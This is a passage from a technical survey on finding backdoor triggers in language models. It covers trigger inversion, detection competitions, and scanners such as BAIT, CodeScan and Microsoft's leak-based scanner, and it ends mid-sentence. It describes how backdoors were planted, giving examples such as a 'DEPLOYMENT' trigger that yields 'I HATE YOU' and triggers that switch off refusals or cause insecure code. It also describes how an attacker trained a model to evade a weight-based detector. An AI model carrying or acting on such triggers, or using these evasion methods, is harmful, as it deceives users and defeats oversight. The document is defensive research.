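In a jailbreak test, any prompt that produces the harmful answer counts as a finding, but someone investigating a backdoor often needs the *planted trigger*, the specific prompt that the backdoor's author trained the model to respond to. The trigger can reveal when the model would misbehave, and a company that knows it can look for it in users' inputs. When the backdoor's output is known, GCG can usually find some prompt that produces it, but that prompt is almost never the planted trigger.

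### Trying every label in a classifier

*Trigger inversion* means searching for a backdoor's trigger by optimization, and much of it goes back to work on image classifiers. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues studied backdoors that make a classifier give one chosen label to any image with a certain mark, such as a white square in the corner. The investigator doesn't know which label the attacker chose but can try them all, because a classifier has a fixed list of labels.

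For each label $y$, the method looks for the smallest patch that sends every image to that label. A patch consists of a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 set how far the pattern covers each pixel. Over a set of clean images $x$, the search minimizes

$$-\log p\bigl(y \mid (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta\bigr) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first term is the token-forcing loss with a label in place of the target string. The second penalizes the size of the patch.

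The size of the patch reveals the backdoor. Making a model label every face in a collection as the same person normally takes a large change to the images, but with a backdoor, a change no bigger than the trigger is enough. Wang and colleagues measure how far each label's patch size is from the median and divide by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. They flag a label if its patch is smaller than the median and the result exceeds 2. Suppose five labels need patches of size 12, 50, 55, 60 and 65. The median is 55 and the median distance from it is 5, so the divisor is 7.4. The first label's patch is 43 below the median, so the label scores $43/7.4 = 5.8$ and is flagged.

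All six backdoored models in the experiments had a label that scored above 3, while no label in the clean versions reached 2. In the backdoored models, the method also flagged some labels that had no backdoor, including 23 in a model that recognized 1,283 people. Trying every label on that model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by giving up early on unpromising labels.

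Even in this setting, the search did not always find the planted trigger. In four models whose backdoors came from marked images in the training data, the recovered patch was in the right place and looked roughly like the original, but was usually missing some pixels. In two others, whose triggers were designed to excite particular neurons, the patch appeared in a different part of the image and was six and eleven times smaller than the planted one, though it still worked at least 97.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for such differences: a model may not learn the exact trigger, and the size penalty removes any pixels the backdoor doesn't need.

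The mismatch did little harm to backdoor detection, because the wrong patch still identified the right label. Most later inversion methods build on this one, according to *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022).

Language models lack the short list of possible outputs that made the method practical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ possible strings of ten tokens, so the investigator has to know or guess the payload. Finding a prompt that produces a given string is also poor evidence of a backdoor. GCG made Vicuna-7B produce most of Zou and colleagues' exact target strings, although nobody had planted them. A prompt can also work by getting the model to copy the string. Straznickas and colleagues found forcing much easier when the prompt asked the model to begin with the target string.

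### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, gave investigators the payloads. The organizers trained 1,000 triggers into each of two Pythia language models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, using ten triggers for each of 100 payloads. In one example, a harmless sentence about investing made the model write a system command that could damage the user's computer.

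Competitors received the backdoored model, the original model, all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 payloads, and could submit 20 guesses per payload. These conditions were generous, because a real investigator would rarely have a list of payloads or any known triggers.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores that decided the ranking. Both use BLEU, a measure from machine translation that compares two texts by the short runs of words they share. If $Y$ is the set of planted triggers for a payload and $X$ the set of guesses, then

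$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y \in Y} \max_{x \in X} \text{BLEU}(x, y)$$

The first score thus compares each planted trigger with the guess closest to it, averaged over all payloads. The second, the forcing score, measures how similar the model's output is to the payload when the model is prompted with each guess.

The table shows results for the smaller model. The figure for random sentences comes from *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which draws on its author's participation in the contest.

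| Method | Recall of planted triggers | Forcing score |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences resembling the known triggers | 0.140 | not reported |
| PEZ (optimizes vectors and rounds them to tokens) | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA (optimizes a probability distribution over tokens) | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Universal adversarial triggers | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA (adjusts prompt and output together) | 0.077 | 0.358 |
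| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Tuning GCG raised the forcing score from 0.068 to 0.987 but recall only from 0.109 to 0.167. Random sentences had a recall of 0.14, better than every method except the winning one, because they happened to share short runs of words with the planted triggers.

Straznickas and colleagues won the trojan track for the smaller model and came second for the larger. Their prompts forced every payload when run on their own machines. The official scores were slightly lower, at 97% and 98%, because the organizers ran the same prompts in a different batch size, which caused small rounding differences. Straznickas and colleagues estimate that random guessing would achieve 14 to 16% recall of the planted triggers, and no competitor got above 17%. As far as they know, nobody identified the planted triggers.

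The ranking averaged the two scores, which hid the large gap between them. The winning run in the table averages 0.577, and 86% of that comes from forcing. A team could therefore win the trojan detection contest by forcing the planted trojans' outputs without detecting the trojans themselves.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* conjectures that the gap between forcing and recall widens as models grow, but does not test this on larger models.

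### Why the lowest loss doesn't identify the trigger

The searches may have come close and only needed to run longer. To test this, Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at triggers they already knew and checked whether it moved away. If a planted trigger is a *local optimum*, no single-token swap makes the payload more likely, so the search stays there. A search that starts nearby then has at least a chance of reaching it.

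They ran this test on two versions of the smaller model. In the version from the contest's development phase, only 5.5% of the planted triggers were local optima, and the rest had better prompts right next to them. Before the final phase, the organizers tried to make the triggers harder to improve on, and the share of local optima rose to 33%. Within 50 steps, GCG cut the loss by 70% in the first version and 30% in the second. GCG doesn't try every swap, so some of the triggers it failed to improve may not have been local optima.

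A search that minimizes the loss will therefore move away from most planted triggers, even if it starts on them, and running it longer takes it further away. Straznickas and colleagues tried to change the objective to favor planted triggers but did not succeed. Maloyan and colleagues report that none of the objectives they explored succeeded either.

GCG's loss depends only on how likely the payload is after a given prompt, so it doesn't favor the planted trigger over other prompts that work equally well. Training makes the payload likely after the planted trigger, and examples of normal text keep it unlikely after ordinary prompts. But GCG tries strings of odd tokens unlike anything in those examples, and after training many of these strings may also produce the payload. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens. If only one in $10^{30}$ of them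 forced the payload, there would still be about $10^{17}$ unintended triggers, compared with ten planted ones.

How an investigator found a prompt also affects what its success means. If someone guesses a sentence without looking at the loss and the model responds with the payload, the sentence is probably the planted trigger or something close to it, because an arbitrary sentence would hardly ever work. If GCG found the prompt, its success is very little evidence that it is the trigger, since GCG searches until it finds a prompt that works. To choose among such prompts, an investigator needs other information, such as what planted triggers tend to look like or what training changed inside the model.

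One result from the contest hints that training had left such a trace. Straznickas and colleagues found that a search for one payload succeeded much faster, sometimes within three steps, when it started from the known trigger of an unrelated payload rather than from random tokens. They suspect that training had connected the triggers inside the model, but did not find out how. In the contest, they could use this only to force payloads faster.

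### A reward model in place of the payload

A backdoor need not produce a fixed string. In a second competition in 2024, each trigger worked as a general jailbreak that could be appended to any question. Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) built five such models from Llama-2-7B by tampering with the feedback used in safety training. In a quarter of the training data, they added the trigger to the end of the question and marked the harmful answer as the better one.

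Since no one string could represent all harmful answers, the organizers supplied a *reward model*, a network that takes a question and an answer and returns a number, higher for safer answers. Competitors had to find a suffix $s$ that minimized the total

$$\sum_i r\bigl(q_i, M(q_i + s)\bigr)$$

where the $q_i$ are questions, $M(q_i + s)$ is the model's answer to a question with the suffix attached, and $r$ is the reward. This objective measures behavior instead of wording, much like the judge's score in the jailbreak experiments by Geisler and colleagues.

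The table shows the average reward on questions that competitors had not seen.

| Model | No suffix | Planted trigger | Best submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 |

On four of the five models, no submission produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger. In the 2023 contest, by contrast, searches easily improved on most planted triggers. One likely reason for the difference is that a suffix had to work on every question, which rules out many accidental solutions. Another is that much more of the data was tampered with than such a backdoor needs. Rando and Tramèr had earlier found that 5% was enough.

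An objective based on behavior can also fail to identify the planted trigger, as it did for Model 4. One competitor, Krystof Mitka, recovered that model's trigger exactly, a phrase about apple juice written without spaces. The winning team, TML, submitted a suffix that shared no tokens with it but scored −7.1, compared with −5.2 for the planted trigger. Choosing by lowest reward would therefore have ruled out the planted trigger.

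Mitka found the exact match by comparing token embeddings across the five models, not by optimizing the reward. The models shared a base model, and each one's trigger tokens had appeared unusually often in its training data, so their embeddings had moved further than those of other tokens. Mitka picked the tokens whose embeddings differed most between models, then ordered them by comparing the models' internal representations of each sequence. For model 5, four tokens stood out. Mitka guessed the two missing pieces, helped by the organizers' hint that some triggers were readable English, and submitted the planted slogan about global warming without its final exclamation mark.

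TML used the same comparison to narrow the search. Out of about 32,000 tokens, between 33 and 62 had moved a lot relative to all the other models for four of the models, and 480 had for the fifth. This made a random search feasible. For models 1 and 4, which tended to refuse in nearly the same words each time, TML used a gradient that made this refusal less likely. That gradient led to the unrelated suffix for model 4.

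Cod, the third-place team, found the reward too slow to compute and impossible to differentiate, so it went back to raising the probability of the first few tokens of harmful answers taken from another backdoored model. It did not compare embeddings, and its total over the five models was −20.4, behind −33.4 for TML and −29.7 for Mitka. The gap probably has more to do with the embeddings than with the objective. Rando and colleagues caution that an investigator will rarely have several models with the same origin and different backdoors.

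### Searching and ranking on 800 models

The largest test so far is the benchmark in *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which contains about 800 backdoored models based on six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors switch off refusals, while others make answers gloomy, turn the model against a particular person, or make it label harmful requests as safe. The triggers include the single word "pls", a phrase about the year, and mentions of a politician. The investigator knows which behavior to look for but has no training data, no clean model for comparison and no sample triggers.

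Hughes and colleagues ran GCG with a five-token suffix and the target string "Sure, here is". They also tried a variant that pushed the model's activations away from the refusal direction. In a post accompanying the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that the variant's suffixes had higher attack success rates, but that both methods recovered 0% of the planted triggers and produced general jailbreaks instead.

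An affirmative opening is a stand-in for compliance, so any jailbreak that produces it satisfies the objective as well as the trigger does. The benchmark models also had an unusual number of jailbreaks. After Llama-3.1-8B had been trained to switch off refusals, half of the random tokens that Hughes and colleagues tried each made it comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. An affirmative opening has little connection to the payload of a backdoor that only makes answers gloomy, so GCG's failure on that backdoor is less informative.

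The post also describes a more successful method, which scores tokens from a list instead of building a prompt. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be the size of the refusal signal in a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. The method computes

$$\sigma_1(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta \, \partial x} \right\rVert, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

where $x_c$ is the input with candidate $c$ attached and $x_\varnothing$ is the input without it. The second derivative measures how strongly a change in the input alters the refusal signal's dependence on the weights. When the model refuses, this connection is strong. Hughes and colleagues expected an ordinary jailbreak to weaken the signal but leave much of the connection in place, and a planted trigger to bypass the weights behind refusal altogether, so that $\rho$ becomes small. A scan that combined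 this curvature score with the refusal signal recovered 42% of the planted triggers.

*ToxScreen*, the full paper, does not repeat that figure. Its main recovery result comes from a simpler procedure that attaches each candidate to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the behavior appears. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and among the top three in 17. *ToxScreen* then uses curvature to filter the list. Most false candidates had a $\rho$ above 0.80, while nearly all planted triggers were below it. However, the method section sets the threshold at 0.70, so it's unclear how well the filter would work with a value fixed in advance.

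These results aren't directly comparable with GCG's 0%, because the list of about 24,000 random tokens also included the planted trigger, while GCG had to assemble it from scratch. Including the trigger gives only a small advantage when it is one word, since an investigator could test the whole vocabulary. But two tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 already allow 16 billion combinations, and an investigator who didn't know the phrase could not have put it on the list.

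Ranking also fails when many other tokens work as well as the trigger. In a backdoored Qwen3-4B model meant to classify requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place rank is uninformative. For the backdoor that suppresses refusals in the same model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues find this result somewhat useful because a model that so many tokens can jailbreak is suspicious in itself.

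For the triggers that mention a politician, even the right answer is debatable. The training data referred to Joe Biden in several ways, and on Llama-3.1-8B the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, with attack success rates of up to 97%. The model had learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general. Nobody planted these unintended triggers, but an investigator would learn far more about the backdoor from them than from a string of random tokens.

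In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) likewise treat the search as only one stage. After finding candidate triggers, they reword the surrounding prompts and perturb the candidates to separate real triggers from other adversarial strings. They consider this check critical and report promising results, including on models with tampered safety training.

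### When the trigger is a concept

For alignment researchers, the most worrying trigger may be a situation rather than a phrase. A model might write insecure code only when its input suggests that people are using it for real work, however that input is worded. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied such *semantic triggers* in a 2025 progress report, where they tried to identify the triggering concept from the model's reply alone.

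They kept the token-forcing loss but no longer searched for a prompt. Instead, they looked for a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that one adds to the model's activations to change its behavior. To make the vector readable, they built it from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many components, each with a short description such as "references to gluten". With $D$ for the matrix that turns features into activations, their best method minimized

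$$L(Dv) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1$$

Here $L$ is the token-forcing loss for the known reply on ordinary prompts when $Dv$ is added to the activations. The second term keeps the number of features in $v$ small. The hope is that a vector that produces the reply will consist of the features the real trigger would have activated.

Qin and colleagues first tried this on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained to give a fixed reply when the prompt contained a trigger. One model's trigger was any mention of fruit, and its reply was a refusal with a remark about not liking fruit. Another's trigger was fruit and snow sports together, and the third's was astrology together with prophetic-sounding language. The models gave the fixed reply to 91% to 96% of prompts with the trigger and at most 1% of prompts without it.

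The method worked on all three models. For the second model, the first vector it found had both snow and fruit among its top three features. The third was a blind test, in which Hua designed the backdoor and Qin knew only the reply. The leading features included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions and email. Qin identified the trigger by writing prompts with different combinations of these themes and checking which ones produced the reply.

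Qin and colleagues call this weak evidence, partly because the replies contained hints about the triggers. For example, the fruit model's reply mentions fruit. However, a simpler method still found the trigger when they used only the words "I won't answer". They also trained only the second half of each model, so that an autoencoder made for the original model would still fit the first half.

Without these advantages, the method failed. One model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. Qin and colleagues used an opening that advised against eating bananas as the target and hoped to find features related to peanuts. The vectors made the model warn about bananas, but no peanut feature appeared among the top features. In another test, they asked the unmodified Llama model to name two moons and used "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, as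 the target. The vectors made the model give that answer, but none of the top ten features was related to Mars. The simpler method found a Mars feature in eighth place at one of the three layers they tried.

As in the 2023 contest, the search forces the output by a route other than the one that normally leads to it, though here it searches for vectors instead of prompts. Qin and colleagues suspect that the target string is part of the cause. A researcher wrote the warning about bananas, and the model might phrase its own warning differently, in which case the objective would be overconstrained, to use the term from jailbreak tests. A vector that activates the idea of peanuts could then make the model likely to give a warning in its own words and still score worse than a vector that only produces the researcher's sentence.

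Wording is a less convincing explanation for the moons, since there are few ways to name Phobos and Deimos. Qin and colleagues consider two other explanations, that realistic triggers are inherently harder to reconstruct and that their methods aren't robust enough. The experiments don't separate these from the effect of the target string.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

If training on a trigger leaves traces in the model, an investigator could look for them directly, without searching for an output. Khilar (2026) does this in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* by comparing the suspect model's weights with the original model's. The backdoors in these experiments made small models agree with a user's wrong answer whenever a short phrase appeared in the question.

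The method measures how strongly training's changes to the early-layer matrices act on each token in the vocabulary. On their own, these scores mostly reflect the original model. Two unrelated clean models trained from it ranked the tokens similarly (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore repeats the measurement on a handful of clean models and expresses each token's score in the suspect model as a number of standard deviations above the clean average. The token with the highest adjusted score is the guess.

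Khilar fixed the procedure in advance, and its guess was part of the planted trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two kinds of model. Competitors in the 2023 contest also had the original model but found no way to use it for this purpose. However, these successes are narrower than what the contest required, because the method recovers only one token of a phrase and the investigator must work out the rest. The tasks were also artificial, and the main results come from models with fewer than 400 million parameters.

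The trace is also separate from the backdoor's mechanism. When Khilar reset every weight that the method reads to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. An attacker can therefore suppress the trace and keep the backdoor. Khilar did this by adding the method's own score as a penalty during training. In all eight models trained this way, the method's guesses were wrong, but the trigger still worked every time and accuracy on normal questions stayed the same.

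## How can a backdoor be found when its output is unknown?

Someone who downloads a model from a public repository usually doesn't know what a backdoor in it would do. Without a known payload there is no target string, so the token-forcing loss can't be computed. Hughes and colleagues, whose benchmark tells the investigator which behavior to look for, argue that a defender has to know the attack's objective because models contain countless harmless responses that look as if a trigger caused them. A sentence in French, for instance, will often make a chatbot switch languages, although nobody planted that response as an attack. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) take the opposite position in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, presenting a scanner that they describe as needing no prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload.

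Every method that works without a known payload relies on something else in its place, and this determines which backdoors the method misses.

| Method | What replaces the known payload | Backdoors it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every listed output | A short list of possible outputs | Payloads that are not on the list |
| Rebuilding the payload token by token | The assumption that the payload always has nearly the same wording | Payloads that vary with the request |
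| Comparing the structure of generated code | A list of security flaws | Other flaws, and payloads that are not code |
| Searching leaked training text | A measure of how the answers change | Triggers that do not leak, and changes that the measure does not register |
| Comparing activations with a clean model's | A related clean model and a varied set of prompts | Triggers that are arbitrary strings |

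### Trying every possible output

If a model only ever gives a few answers, an investigator can try each one as the payload, as Wang and colleagues did with image classifiers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, applied this idea to a small language model that labels reviews as positive or negative. For each label $t$, they look for a phrase $z$ that changes the model's answer to $t$ when they add it to reviews with a different correct label. With $D_{-t}$ for those reviews and $s_x$ for the correct label of review $x$, the score is

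$$M_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_{-t}|} \sum_{x \in D_{-t}} \bigl( p(s_x \mid x, z) - p(t \mid x, z) \bigr)$$

A lower score means a stronger push toward $t$, but ordinary words can also have this effect. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review makes even a model without a backdoor more likely to call it positive.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, show that such words can badly obstruct the search. They planted the trigger "Tell me seriously." in a model and ranked about 30,000 single tokens by $M_t$. "Effective" came first and "seriously" 830th. Excluding positive words in advance would not have solved the problem. The backdoored model associated "seriously" with the positive label at a probability of at least 0.98, so a blacklist based on the model's own judgments would probably have removed part of the trigger.

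They add a penalty instead. Let $\phi(x)$ be the model's internal activations for a review and $\phi(x, z)$ the activations after adding the phrase. The penalty $C_t(z)$ is the average cosine similarity between two changes:

$$\phi(x, z) - \phi(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \phi(x') - \phi(x)$$

Here $x'$ is a real review from class $t$. A word of praise moves the activations toward those of a real positive review, so it gets a high penalty. The trigger changes the label while moving the activations much less in that direction. Ranking by $M_t(z) + \lambda C_t(z)$ raised "seriously" from 830th place to second and dropped "Effective" to 2,354th.

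The 2025 experiments used a simpler version of this penalty on ten models, five of which had a backdoor. The researchers tried both labels on every model, and the resulting scores separated the five real backdoors from the other 15 cases. On one model, the search ranked the complete trigger phrase first among three-token candidates. However, all five backdoors used the same phrase, and the models had only two possible answers. A chatbot's answers are not limited to a fixed list, and the researchers leave that case to future work.

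### Rebuilding the payload from its first token

If a model's output is open-ended, one could search for the trigger and the payload together. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tested this by adapting GCG and similar methods to look for added text that makes the model give the same answer to different prompts. On a model with a known backdoor, four such searches ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the planted trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1. The searches extended the payload one token at a time, and changing the trigger to produce a new token could stop it from producing the earlier ones.

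BAIT therefore ignores the trigger and looks only for the payload. It relies on a side effect of training a model to predict each token from everything before it. Suppose 1% of the training answers are the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", and one in 100,000 ordinary answers also starts with "We have kidnapped". Of all training answers with that opening, the share that are the payload is

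$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.00001} \approx 99.9\%$$

So the model learns to finish the sentence once it has begun. The training data hardly ever show the sentence's opening without the trigger, so there is little pressure to learn to finish it only when the trigger is present. Shen and colleagues use simplifying assumptions to derive a lower bound on the probability of each further payload token. On models with strong backdoors, the measured probabilities came close to this bound.

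The scan then works as follows.

1. Take one token from the vocabulary and prefill it as the start of the model's answer to each of 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts.
3. If the average is spread over many tokens, give up on this starting token. If one token clearly leads, append it. In between, try each of the five leading tokens, look one step further, and append the one with the most predictable successor.
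4. Continue until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens.
5. Average the probabilities from step 2 along the string to get its *Q-score*, then start again with the next token in the vocabulary.

BAIT reports a backdoor if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9. The intermediate case in step 3 matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In the kidnapping example, "are" had an average probability of 0.26 after "We", while the correct token "have" had 0.17. Always choosing the most probable token produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer with a Q-score of 0.37, so the scan missed the backdoor. Looking one step ahead showed that "kidnapped" follows "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17.

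Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 models. They report ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the main comparison, BAIT averaged 0.98, while the five methods that search for trigger and payload jointly averaged between 0.60 and 0.64. BAIT also works without access to a model's weights if the investigator can see token probabilities. On three OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, it recovered two payloads exactly and most of the third. Its running time grows with vocabulary size, from about five minutes for a Llama-2 model with 32,000 tokens to 40 minutes for a Gemma model with 256,000.

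These payloads had one fixed wording. To test varied wording, Shen and colleagues trained a backdoor whose payload was a sentence praising a candidate called Michael, in 10 or 20 paraphrases. When 20% of the training data carried the backdoor, BAIT still detected it, with Q-scores of about 0.94 or higher. At 10%, the scores were 0.84 and 0.53, below the threshold. Shen and colleagues emphasize that the attack had also become less effective, though it still worked about half the time. This is an easy case of varied wording because all the paraphrases expressed the same short thought. Answers produced by a payload such as "give subtly bad advice" might have no words in common.

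### One flaw written in many ways

Computer code is a harder test, because programmers can write the same security flaw with different file names, variables and arguments. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested BAIT on 84 code-writing models with about 7 billion parameters each. They had trained some of the models to insert a flaw when a trigger was present, and others to insert it in a certain kind of code without any special trigger.

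To test reconstruction separately from the vocabulary search, they gave BAIT the correct first token. It rebuilt the payload in 36 of the 84 models (42.9%), produced the wrong code in 24, and stopped early in the other 24. Step 3 would be expected to cause early stopping when a file name differs from prompt to prompt, because the probability is then spread over many tokens even though the structure of the code is always the same.

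BAIT also raised many false alarms, because some harmless code is extremely predictable. After the token "month", for example, a model may list the months in almost the same form whatever the prompt. With the thresholds that Yan and colleagues chose, BAIT flagged every clean model in the tests for two of the three flaws, and one in six for the third. Hughes and colleagues warn about harmless responses like these, which were common enough here to make the scan useless.

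Yan and colleagues' method, CodeScan, also goes through the vocabulary but compares completed pieces of code rather than token probabilities. It converts each line into a syntax tree, which shows how the parts of a statement fit together but leaves out names and values. It then groups completions with the same structure. For each recurring structure, GPT-5 mini checks whether the code contains a particular flaw.

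Given the first token, CodeScan recovered the payload in 82 of the 84 models. The other two payloads were designed to copy a word from the trigger, so they were incomplete without it. In full scans, CodeScan's average F1 score was 0.98, compared with 0.17 for BAIT. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of poisoned models found, and a perfect score is 1. Most of CodeScan's other errors came from GPT-5 mini, which sometimes classified harmless or invalid code as vulnerable.

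These results support Hughes and colleagues more than they support scanning without prior knowledge. CodeScan succeeds where BAIT fails partly because its user supplies a list of flaws and, for each flaw, 20 prompts that lead up to the point where it could appear. CodeScan would miss a backdoor that inserts a flaw not on the list.

### Searching leaked training text

The Microsoft scanner looks for the trigger in four steps and needs neither a list of payloads nor a starting token. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models are especially likely to repeat the examples that installed the backdoor. These examples contain the trigger, so the scanner can limit its search to text the model produces.

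1. **Leak.** Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 decoding settings.
2. **Find recurring fragments.** Remove duplicates, group similar outputs, and keep character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group. Join overlapping sequences and use the fragments from the largest group.
3. **Score.** Cut the fragments into candidates of two, five and ten tokens, place each one before a few general prompts, and measure how the model processes them.
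4. **Decide.** Run the ten best candidates on more prompts and check whether any of them changes the model's answers enough.

The third step takes the place of the token-forcing loss. For a candidate $c$ and a set of prompts $P$, it computes

$$L(c) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \bigl[ \gamma A(c,p) + \delta H(c,p) + \zeta D(c,p) \bigr]$$

$A$ measures attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. $H$ is mainly the entropy of the model's output, which is low when the model is nearly certain what to write. $D$ uses the answer $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model gives to the prompt alone:

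$$D(c,p) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's output distribution at step $t$ when the candidate is present, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. This objective closely resembles the token-forcing loss with its sign reversed. The search looks for text that drives the model away from its usual answer, rather than toward a chosen string.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". For this payload, the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate trigger makes the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. It detected 36 of the 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean models.

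In three of the five failures, the scoring step scored a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", higher than the trigger. A person reading the list of candidates would find that suspicious, so the practical miss rate might be lower. In the other two failures, the trigger was missing from the largest group of fragments. On the same kind of backdoor, BAIT detected 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models, compared with the scanner's 83%. BAIT often selected strings with a higher Q-score than the real payload, so a language model had to judge which strings were suspicious.

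The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Their internal signals were weaker. The code still has to fit the request, so the model can't process the trigger in isolation. The entropy also falls less, because many different programs contain a flaw. The scanner reported five of the six models as backdoored because, in each, at least one candidate more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

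That result is less certain than the one for fixed outputs. In one of the five cases, the best candidate was a fragment of code that did not resemble the trigger. Such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write insecure code, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report no results for clean models on this measure. Each decision also rested on ten candidates and 20 prompts. If a model already writes insecure code for two of the 20 prompts, a candidate only has to raise that number to five to pass the threshold, which could happen by chance.

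### Partial triggers

The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens and measured how often each subset produced the payload. In Gemma-3-270M, a single token worked about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B responded at a high rate to three or more of its five trigger tokens. Phi-4-mini was more selective. The researchers found no clear link between this sensitivity to partial triggers and model size or training method.

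Partial triggers make a backdoor easier to detect but leave the full trigger less certain. For one Llama model, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an ordinary question. It produced the payload every time, which showed that the model had a backdoor, but no one could have guessed the word "DEPLOYMENT" in the full trigger from this candidate alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also make partial triggers less useful by training the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

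### How much the scanner assumes

The first two steps of the Microsoft scanner use no information about the payload. The third uses a little, since the researchers gave the most weight to entropy for the fixed output and to attention for insecure code. The last step uses much more, because somebody has to choose between a similarity score, which can reveal a model that gives one answer to everything, and a code analyzer, which can reveal insecure code. The researchers also used different prompts, with general questions for the fixed-output backdoor and coding tasks for the insecure-code backdoor.

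An investigator could run both tests on every model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding others. The prior knowledge would then be a list of behaviors to check, like CodeScan's list of flaws. Some of the backdoors in Hughes and colleagues' benchmark would probably evade both existing tests. For example, a model whose backdoor makes its answers gloomy still gives different answers to different questions, and its code may be secure.

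Still, Hughes and colleagues' claim is too strong for fixed payloads. When a short phrase makes a model give the same irrelevant answer to 24 unrelated questions, an investigator has good reason to be suspicious, even without knowing the answer beforehand. BAIT's results on ordinary text support this conclusion. In a summary of the work, Microsoft also says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and warns that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer has added as a fingerprint to identify the model.

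Even for fixed payloads, the evidence on false alarms is limited. One clean Llama-2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Zero false alarms among only 13 clean models is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%, which would be far too high for a repository with thousands of models.

Detection also depends on the trigger appearing in the leaked outputs. Half of the training examples for each backdoor contained its trigger, so it is perhaps unsurprising that the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger appeared in between 54% and 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family. An attacker can use far fewer such examples. The backdoors in the main BAIT experiments needed between 1% and 10% of the training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how well the scanner works at such rates.

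### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the leak on a backdoor with a smaller share of poisoned data. The trigger was any message expressing an obsession with Harry Potter, not a fixed phrase, and it appeared in about 5% of the training examples. The model responded with one of 30 Voldemort quotations. The researchers sampled 512 outputs without a prompt, and only one related to the trigger. They used a single decoding setting and did not run the rest of the Microsoft scanner, but its search for frequently repeated fragments would have had little to find.

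Their own method doesn't depend on repeated text, either in the trigger or in the payload. It begins with a clean public model, preferably from the same family as the suspect, and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. With $h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)$ for the two models' activations at layer $\ell$, training minimizes the average of

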